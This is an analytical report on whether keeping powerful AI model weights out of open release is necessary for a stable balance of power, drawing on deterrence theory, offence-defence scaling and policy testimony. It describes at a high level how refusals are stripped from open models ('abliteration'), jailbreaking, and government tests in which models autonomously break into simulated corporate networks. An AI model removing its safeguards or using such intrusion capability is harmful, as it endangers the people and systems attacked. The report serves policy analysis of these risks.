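# Would a stable balance of power require keeping powerful AI models out of open release?

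## The claim, its premises and its terms

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify it. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should release the most capable models this way. One argument against doing so is that a world in which many states, companies and smaller groups have powerful AI can maintain a stable balance of power only if nobody offers the most capable models for general download. A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can dominate or destroy the others without suffering losses it would find unacceptable. The argument assumes that wide access helps attackers more than defenders and that whoever holds a model can retune it to serve any purpose.

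### Open weights, open source and hosted models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the outputs come close to what the developers want. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this process as very resource-intensive. The result, however, is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who obtains the weights has the working model without the expense of making it. The new holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, with far less computing power than the original training took.

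People often call such models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training code and enough information about its training data for others to rebuild it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, classifies most so-called open-source models as open-weight, because their developers keep back the data and the training pipeline. Some licences also depart from the usual criteria for open-source software, and CSET gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example. Licence restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. The weights matter most for the question of stability, because a user who has them can run and change the model even without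 the training data needed to rebuild it from scratch.

A hosted model stays with its developer, and other people use it only through the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and repair a fault for every user at once. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned their accounts and strengthened its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have been able to see how they used it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed services, through releases with conditions on access, to unrestricted download.

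A developer cannot take back published weights. It can remove its own download page, but other people keep their copies and can share them, modified or not. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a hosted model later but cannot close an open one. If the developer corrects a flaw, the new version helps only the users who install it. Because a release can't be undone, there is reason for caution when the danger is uncertain, but this is not evidence of how large the danger is.

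Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights in late 2026. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, as the low-priced competitors of the closed American models. In the United States, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer some open weights, and Meta announced in August that it was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would later open a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Some Chinese firms have become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models. In December DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to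 withhold the weights of its most powerful systems.

### The argument

In this report, a restriction is any rule or agreement that stops developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. The case for a restriction has five premises.

1. A balance of power is stable only if the actors able to do mass harm are few enough for others to deter or stop them.
2. When attackers and defenders have equal access to a capable model, attackers gain more in at least one domain that matters.
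3. Anyone can retune open weights.
4. Closure would keep the capability from dangerous actors for long enough to matter.
5. Nothing weaker would do.

The premise about numbers comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence works when a potential attacker expects retaliation and cares about it, and the more potential attackers there are, the more likely it is that one of them does not. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recalls that strategists spent whole careers on finding a stable nuclear strategy for largely two players, whereas giving everyone access to the most powerful AI would mean 8.3 billion. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, similarly argues that mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other would strike in return, breaks down as the number of actors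 grows. Its conclusion goes well beyond restricting publication, to an American and Chinese government monopoly on the most advanced AI, though it also raises concerns about what the two governments would do with it. Wroe's comparison is a good reason to expect instability, but it does not show how many players it would take to cause it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, starts from the same idea but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026, he calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that wide distribution creates it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, he expects widely available AI to make every computer system more secure, and adds that defenders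 will get more out of the same models than criminals because they will have more computing power. This reasoning holds where attack and defence roughly cancel each other out once both sides have the same tools.

Supporters of a restriction deny that the gains open models give to attackers and defenders always cancel out. The offence-defence balance is how much defenders must spend or achieve to cancel a given effort by attackers. An unfavourable balance in one domain is enough for the argument, because attackers choose where to strike, and secure computers don't protect anyone from an engineered epidemic. An industry letter of July 2026 maintains that open models strengthen defence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely to him, and named biology as the domain that worried him. He also wrote that tests before release should settle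 such questions. The two sides could both be right about different domains, and in that case the premise would still hold.

Even a large advantage for attackers would matter less if developers could publish models that stayed harmless. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says he thinks they cannot, because anyone can download the weights of a model trained not to hack and train it to hack again. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the belief that open models pose a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones, and stresses their flexibility, their lower cost and the check they place on government interference. These benefits can be weighed against the risk, but they do not show that retraining a model to do harm is difficult.

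"Tunability" has no standard definition, and Tse and colleagues prefer "tamperability", meaning that malicious users can strip out a model's safety features. Here tunability means how easily and how far someone who holds a model can change its skills, refusals and goals. Some of these may be easier to change than others. Removing refusals is common enough to have its own name, "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Teaching a model a new skill also takes suitable data. Tse and colleagues observe that even running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so it is too strong to say that "anyone" can alter those models. But one capable group can alter a model and publish it for people who could not have done the work themselves. Jailbreaking, which means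 talking a model out of its refusals, falls outside this definition because it leaves the weights unchanged and also works on hosted models.

Whether closure would help depends on substitutes, which are other routes to the same capability: a rival's model, a stolen copy, or a copy made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If a dangerous group can get an equivalent model elsewhere within weeks, withholding the model achieves little. How long is "long enough" depends on what defenders do with the time. The last premise rules out less restrictive remedies, such as compulsory testing before release, safeguards that survive retuning, or a period in which selected defenders have a model before its weights come out. If one of these worked, a stable balance would not require closure.

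### What "precondition" means

Calling a restriction a precondition of a stable balance means that it is necessary, though it may not be sufficient. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He remarks that it is irrelevant whether such a government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model may be one that it trains in secret. The balance could therefore fail in this way even if every developer in the world kept its weights private.

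The proof of necessity starts with no restriction in place and somebody publishing a sufficiently capable model. Anyone can then retune it for attack. In at least one domain, neither defenders' equal access to the model nor any measure weaker than restriction makes up for this. There are then too many actors capable of mass harm to deter or stop, so the balance is unstable. The proof assumes, without saying so, that somebody would publish such a model if no rule prevented it. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights suggests that commercial caution can partly substitute for a rule, but the assumption holds if even one company keeps publishing models at that level.

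That proof does not rely on the premise that keeping models closed would work. Suppose it would not work, because dangerous actors obtain the capability whether or not developers publish. It would still be true that a stable balance requires a restriction, but only because no stable balance is possible, with or without one. The argument would then give no reason to restrict anything, and money and political effort might do more good in vaccines or secure software.

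A restriction can also be worth having even if a stable balance of power doesn't require it. It might prevent or delay a catastrophe in a world that would have been fairly stable anyway. Someone who doubts the strict claim can support the policy on those grounds, but would then have to weigh the reduction in risk against the restriction's drawbacks.

### Versions of the claim

A restriction might cover all capable models or only those past some threshold of danger. The broad version has few public defenders. When Alexander looked in August 2026 for the people who wanted open weights banned, he found that nobody admitted to leading that side and that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in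 which developers publish a model when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris asked an earlier Canadian committee for a stricter law, which would forbid even developing models above a certain level of capability until developers could prove them safe. He also wanted the law to address open-source development of dangerously powerful models.

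The gap between the broad and the narrow version may shrink with time. A fixed threshold catches more models each year as capabilities rise, and Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. DeepSeek's policy uses a moving threshold instead. According to Inc. Russia, the company will sort each model into one of three levels in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open models goes to the lowest level, and DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks. A model that equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones needs further assessment and an ethics committee's approval. If a model matches the leading closed systems in even one area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights.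 The scheme is based on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Its weakness is that a dangerous model can rank low because somebody else has already published one as good.

A restriction can also be temporary or permanent. A temporary one makes sense if defenders need time, for instance to repair software before attackers have the same tools. If attackers would keep their advantage however long defenders prepared, only a permanent restriction would preserve the balance, and it would have to keep working as other developers caught up. Alexander prefers to wait. He expects that open weights will not be sustainable in the long run, and that governments will ban them soon after the first serious harm, well before hackers or terrorists could cause a collapse. He concedes that AI might advance so fast, and bioterrorists strike so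 rarely, that no small attack would come first as a warning. Even if one did, a ban at that point would stop only later models, because the weights used to cause the harm would already be in circulation and could not be recalled.

Finally, one country might act alone, or all might act together. American officials were reportedly considering in July 2026 whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This would restrict the models' use rather than their release, and Amodei objected that it would not address misuse, because dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He thought even compulsory testing would have to be global to be effective. A Chinese rule on publication would reach further than an American one, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open weights. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed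 an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, with possible limits on the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Webster, writing before that proposal, thought Beijing had yet to decide how to balance openness against control, and noted that Xi Jinping had endorsed both in a July speech.

### Bourgon's testimony

Malo Bourgon made one of the clearest public statements of the claim to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons on 26 November 2025. He is the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. A committee member had asked what safeguards legislators could put in place to prevent harm. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025), Bourgon replied that he finds it hard to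 imagine a stable world once developers succeed in building ever more capable systems with both military and civilian uses. He gave the example of a model that helps to discover new drugs and might also help someone create a biological weapon more powerful than any before it. He asked whether such a model should be open source, by which he evidently meant open-weight, and said that spreading such models openly and for ever "could create a world that's unstable and that we won't be able to control".

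He then defended openness below that level: "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks." He therefore holds the threshold version of the claim, and his position is closer to the international version than to the national one. Earlier in the session he had told the committee that when one actor slows down, it does little to stop another from building the same system, and he had called for countries to agree on which frontiers of AI development to leave alone.

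Bourgon said only "could", in answer to a question during a five-minute exchange. He asserted that wide access would be dangerous and illustrated the danger from biology, but did not argue that attackers would gain more than defenders, that closed models would stay closed, or that weaker measures would fail. His main concern that day was that people would lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and he thought some of the same safeguards would help against both dangers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it does so, though one of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open weights itself. The balance-of-power argument does not need that evidence, because it concerns what people would do to one another with models that work as their holders intend.

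## What makes a balance of power stable

The argument's first premise is about how many actors can cause mass harm. Deterrence is easier when there are few of them, but it can still fail, since even two states may fight if one expects to win outright. Stability also depends on whether victims can identify their attackers, whether attackers have anything to lose, how far ahead the strongest actor is, and whether the others can join forces against it. Publishing a model's weights makes some of these conditions harder to meet and others easier.

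### The conditions of stability

Two rivals have one relationship to manage. They can study each other's intentions, set up a hotline and learn which moves the other would treat as an attack. Twenty powers have 190 such relationships, and a million actors have about 500 billion, so nearly every pair would be strangers. Countries of many millions can live in peace, but their citizens rely on a state far stronger than any of them, not on threatening each other one to one.

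A state can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI may make some attacks harder to trace, which could tempt attackers who expect to stay unidentified. It adds that doubt about the culprit raises the risk of conflict between great powers. A state might, for example, blame a rival for an attack by a small group. Open weights make tracing harder still, because the developer cannot see who uses them.

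The culprit must also care about retaliation. A government has cities, territory and its survival to protect, whereas a terrorist group may have no territory and its members may be willing to die. A weaker country can still deter a stronger one. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives the example of North Korea, which the United States could defeat but leaves alone because of the damage North Korean nuclear weapons would do first.

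A balance also fails if one actor gets far enough ahead to disarm the others before they can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues list several inventions that might make this possible, such as sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines or a shield that stops ballistic missiles. They think the largest lead could come from automating AI research. In their illustration, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges a similar danger in his essay for Meta. He writes that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers.

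Open weights can help meet this condition, because an actor that is behind narrows the leader's advantage by downloading a strong model, unless the leader keeps its best model secret.

Weaker actors can also make up for a lead by combining, if the lead is small enough and they have time to do so. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of three equal rivals. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong as each rival and weaker than the three together. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as strong as each rival and stronger than all three together. This calculation overstates the coalition's strength, because allies rarely pool everything they have. But it also leaves out nuclear weapons, which let a weak state deter a much stronger one.

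### States, firms and individuals

Open weights have different effects on the balance of power among states, among firms and among individuals. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a world dominated by the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. If computing capacity were the only source of power, a coalition of every other country, including China, could not balance the United States, because it would have only a third of the American capacity. But there are other sources of power, and rival companies control much of the American share.

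The United States and China can both train their own models, so neither depends on the weights the other's companies publish. Published weights matter more to what Segal calls middle AI powers, including India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union, which want to depend less on Washington and Beijing. He warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models during a dispute over tax or regulation. A state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has some protection against this, but small hostile states can download the same model.

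The balance between firms and governments is less settled. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal sees no predictable balance yet between AI firms and the American state. He cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as the American military was using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, he writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Open weights reduce leading firms' hold over their customers. They also reduce what a government can achieve by pressuring one firm, because other people already have copies of the model.

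Individuals who can run a capable model themselves depend less on firms and governments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for a balance in which business, government and the crowd check one another. Open weights strengthen the crowd, but they also give some individuals new means of attack. The case for restricting open release is mainly about these individuals and small groups, and a healthier balance among states or firms would do little to deter them. Yet restricting release to guard against them could leave smaller states and ordinary users with less protection from those who still control the models.

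### The arithmetic of numbers

Suppose N people or groups have a dangerous capability, and each has the same chance, p, of attempting mass harm, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them makes an attempt is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, this is about 0.002% for twenty holders and 63% for a million. As long as the total risk is small, doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it.

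Literary Hub cites an estimate that 30,000 people in the world have the skills to create a new pathogen, and considers what would happen if AI chatbots raised the number to 300,000. If each person's chance of making an attempt stayed at one in a million, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from about 3% to 26%.

| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success, if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |
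|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |

One in a million is only an illustrative value for p, and the result also depends on the period p covers. If p is a yearly chance, 30,000 holders would have about a 45% chance of producing at least one attempt in twenty years. p is also unlikely to be the same for a government as for a private person. Twenty holders with a 5% chance each would be about as dangerous as a million holders with a one-in-a-million chance each. Limiting a capability to a few actors is therefore safe only if those few are very unlikely to use it.

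Holders also differ in ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, and they expect that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. A capable model might allow more people to make a serious attempt and make each attempt more likely to succeed. But most people who download a model would still lack the materials, equipment or patience for such an attack. N should count only the people who could act on the model's output, who may be a small fraction of those who have it.

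The formula also treats attempts as independent, although one attack may inspire others and a political crisis may provoke many people at once. Suppose that in half of all years nobody attempts an attack, and that in the other half each of a million holders has a two-in-a-million chance of attempting one. The average chance per holder is still one in a million. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year falls from 63% to 43%, but the chance of two or more rises from 26% to 30%. Clusters of attacks could matter more than single ones if they overwhelm the defence. However, a first attack may also lead the authorities to stop the next.

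Most importantly, the formula leaves out what well-behaved holders do with the same capability. If they use it for defence, each attempted attack becomes less likely to succeed. If the number of holders rises from 30,000 to 300,000, each attempt must become ten times less likely to succeed to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same. A rise from twenty holders to a million would require a 50,000-fold reduction, assuming that all holders are equally dangerous. Where attack and defence are roughly even, a large well-behaved majority might restrain a few rogue users or rogue AI systems, much as a mostly law-abiding society restrains its criminals. But if a single attack can cause a catastrophe before anyone can respond, the size of the majority makes little difference.

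### Deterring states and denying everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring the great powers and keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. Among the great powers they expect a standoff, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals would begin with espionage and might then secretly tamper with a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, giving saboteurs years to strike.

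Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists and that states only need to recognise it. But their analogy with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas rivals may not notice a dangerous AI project in time or agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. They acknowledge the danger of escalation, and recommend inspections, clear warnings about which steps would follow which, and building large data centres far from cities. These measures might make the standoff safer, but the claim that it would be stable still rests largely on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

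Sabotage also requires a target that rivals can find and disable, such as the large building full of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can run copies in many places, so destroying the original data centre no longer removes the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence requires keeping destabilising capabilities in the hands of "rational actors". They therefore propose that governments track advanced chips, help companies protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and agree not to allow the release of models as capable as expert virologists.

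This plan would not leave a single state in control. The three consider it unrealistic to secure American model weights against theft by another superpower. Trying could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also think that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a state to use a biological weapon. Few would therefore hold such models, but each side would have to accept the other's capabilities.

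Their proposal is also far narrower than a ban on open weights. They want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely, and would limit a technology only if it favours attackers and the harm could become catastrophic. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they call unrestricted distribution debatable. They class biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as catastrophic. This is a judgement about how attack compares with defence in those two domains, and small numbers alone do not establish it.

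### Wide distribution as the balance

Zuckerberg expects stability to come from the opposite policy. He set out his position in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), an opinion article published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, two weeks before the longer essay. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him as saying the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'* reports that he also wrote that the idea of making AI safe through an extreme concentration of power "seems dangerous".

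The thought experiment about superintelligent lawyers in the essay for Meta leaves out the case most relevant to a restriction, in which perhaps twenty governments and companies have the most capable models and keep each other in check. The comparison with lawyers also depends on a court, where a judge's decision binds both clients. Two equally well-armed enemies have no judge and may only do each other more harm.

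Zuckerberg relies on more than equality. He expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models, and he wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. This resembles how a state keeps peace among its citizens, and it is a more plausible basis for stability than equality. But extra computing power helps only if defenders can turn it into protection in time. The arrangement would also make the balance depend partly on governments having capabilities that the public lacks.

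In his reply in Open Forum, David Wroe argues that even if wide distribution eventually produced a stable balance, the world might first suffer cyberattacks and other harms so severe that it never reached the future Zuckerberg predicts. He compares the policy to giving everyone on Earth a very big gun and hoping that the good people outshoot the bad. The comparison is imperfect because a model that finds flaws in software can also help fix them, and Wroe concedes that AI is much more than a weapon. His argument about timing does not depend on the comparison, since attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, while defenders may need months to fix the flaws it can find.

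Wroe also says that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his strategy, and doubts that a strategy with such an exemption can be reliable against cyberattacks. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta is less clear-cut. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, and says that society should change its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. This record is some evidence that few people want to carry out such attacks, but weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people could. Changing the strategy later also would not recall weights that had already been published.

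Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has power over AI rather than whether people can control it at all. On control, Zuckerberg argues in the essay that many AI agents with different goals would keep one another in check. That depends on most of the agents continuing to serve their users, which a balance of power among those users cannot ensure.

### Chaos or monopoly

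The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. If millions of people could destroy a city, somebody would, even if very few wanted to. In the formula, N is so large and success so likely that even a tiny p leads to disaster. Bostrom argued that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery without much stronger policing and global governance than it has now.

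*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes an American and Chinese monopoly because of the same fear. Training an advanced AI system becomes cheaper over time, so more and more actors could build a dangerous one, and stopping them would take increasingly intrusive enforcement. The public could still use AI for purposes such as medicine, but only through systems the two governments had checked. The post dismisses defence as an alternative because an attacker could release two pandemics at once, and preparing for several is much more expensive than launching them. It claims that defensive costs would grow exponentially with the number of threats, but gives no figures.

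A commenter on the post replies that a handful of people may be able to harm the strongest powers but never defeat them, and that this is good. The commenter thinks rulers took ordinary people seriously only after firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that cheap weapons would again protect people from their rulers. This history is a poor guide to weapons of mass harm. Peasants with guns could threaten a ruler only if many of them acted together, so their power depended on how many people shared their grievance. Someone with a dangerous pathogen needs no supporters, and would kill other ordinary people as readily as rulers.

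The commenter's distinction between harm and defeat limits the first premise, though. Many attackers who each cause local damage do not upset a balance of power, just as ordinary crime does not overthrow a state. The number of actors becomes decisive when a small group could cause a disaster as large as a pandemic, or provoke a war between great powers by hiding its part in an attack. If a published model gave many people that ability and nothing else stopped them, the balance would not last. If the model enabled only lesser harms, open release could make life more dangerous without making the balance unstable.

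Restricting the publication of weights would not create a monopoly either, because companies in several countries could still train competing models and offer the public access through their servers. In Open Forum, Wroe similarly rejects the choice between unrestricted access and concentrated power, and calls instead for regulation by elected governments. The pressure towards monopoly would come later, if cheaper training allowed many more groups to build dangerous models themselves. Governments would then have to supervise anyone with enough chips or accept that more groups would have such models.

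A single government that tried to do this by getting far ahead of all others would risk provoking an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American project to build superintelligence first, because China could see the data centre from space and would have strong reasons to attack it. They suggest that rivals could instead control dangerous materials in parallel, since neither gains if terrorists obtain them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States set up the Nunn–Lugar programme to help secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, while both countries kept their nuclear arsenals.

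## Offence and defence in computer security

The argument's second premise is that attackers gain more than defenders in at least one important domain when both have the same model. Computer security offers the most evidence, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without harming anyone, and because AI agents have broken into a real company. Attacks are becoming much cheaper. Defenders could still gain more than attackers in the long run, but only if they repair their systems fast enough.

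### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the offence-defence balance in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy another's army and take its territory than to defend its own. He also described the balance in terms of money. Defence has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar a rival spends on attack with ten cents of its own, but if it needs ten dollars, a rich country may be unable to protect itself from a poor one.

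A balance of power depends on how much strength each side has, whereas the offence-defence balance depends on what that strength can do in attack and defence. Two countries with identical armies are equally powerful, but each has a reason to attack first if the first to strike will win. A weak country can be safe beside a strong one if a small garrison can hold the mountains between them. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely, but whether this makes people safer depends on the offence-defence balance.

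In computer security, attackers look for flaws that let them enter a system, copy its data or shut it down. Defenders look for the same flaws, repair them with patches, watch for intruders and keep backups. The balance between attackers and defenders varies by target. A bank whose staff watch its network day and night is harder to attack than a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment, even if the attacker uses the same model against both.

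### When publication helps defenders

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, allows time for a patch and then tells the public. OpenAI borrowed from this practice in 2019 when it delayed publishing the weights of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI's critics drew on the same practice to argue that defenders needed such models to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the lessons of software flaws apply to AI research.

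They argue that publication adds little danger if attackers would soon discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another. They reject the excuse that someone else is about to publish anyway, because each researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. Attackers must also be able to use what they read, so publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. Published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

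How much publishing a flaw helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about it, how many people will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. All four factors favour publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. The factors are much less favourable for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be similarly hard to remedy. For example, criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing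 AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

Publishing a model that can hack differs from disclosing one software flaw after the program's maker has prepared a patch. The model gives everyone a tool for finding many flaws in many programs, and most of their makers will have had no warning. The favourable verdict on disclosure therefore may not extend to publishing such models, even though hacking exploits software flaws. On the other hand, small organisations may also gain a great deal from a free download, because they are less able than a large technology company to train or buy a strong model.

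### More investment on both sides

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict, the increase favours attackers while investments are small and defenders once they are large. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A model that searches code cheaply has much the same effect as a large increase in both sides' budgets.

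Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately with equally good tools, so each has the same chance, q, of finding any given flaw. The defender immediately patches whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker found it and the defender missed it, and the chance of that is q(1 − q) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]^10.

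| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

The two sides improve equally from row to row. At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, who finds flaws that the defender has not yet found. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker's skill is of little use.

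A head start helps the defender in the middle range, where the risk is highest. If the defender is always one row ahead of the attacker, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw never exceeds about 40%. Slow patching hurts the defender. If the defender installs only nine in ten patches in time, the attacker's chance levels off at about 65%, however good both searches become.

Real software also differs from the example. Programmers keep adding code with new flaws, which helps attackers, but defenders benefit when both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result makes it plausible that defenders will eventually have the advantage, but it does not show how close the world is to that turning point or how much damage attackers could do first.

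### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated attacks against networks it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has around 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

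A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the first range in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and a longer-term trend. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. The estimates are rough because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks.

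AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all twelve attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful attack as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only the objective and devised new techniques when they were blocked.

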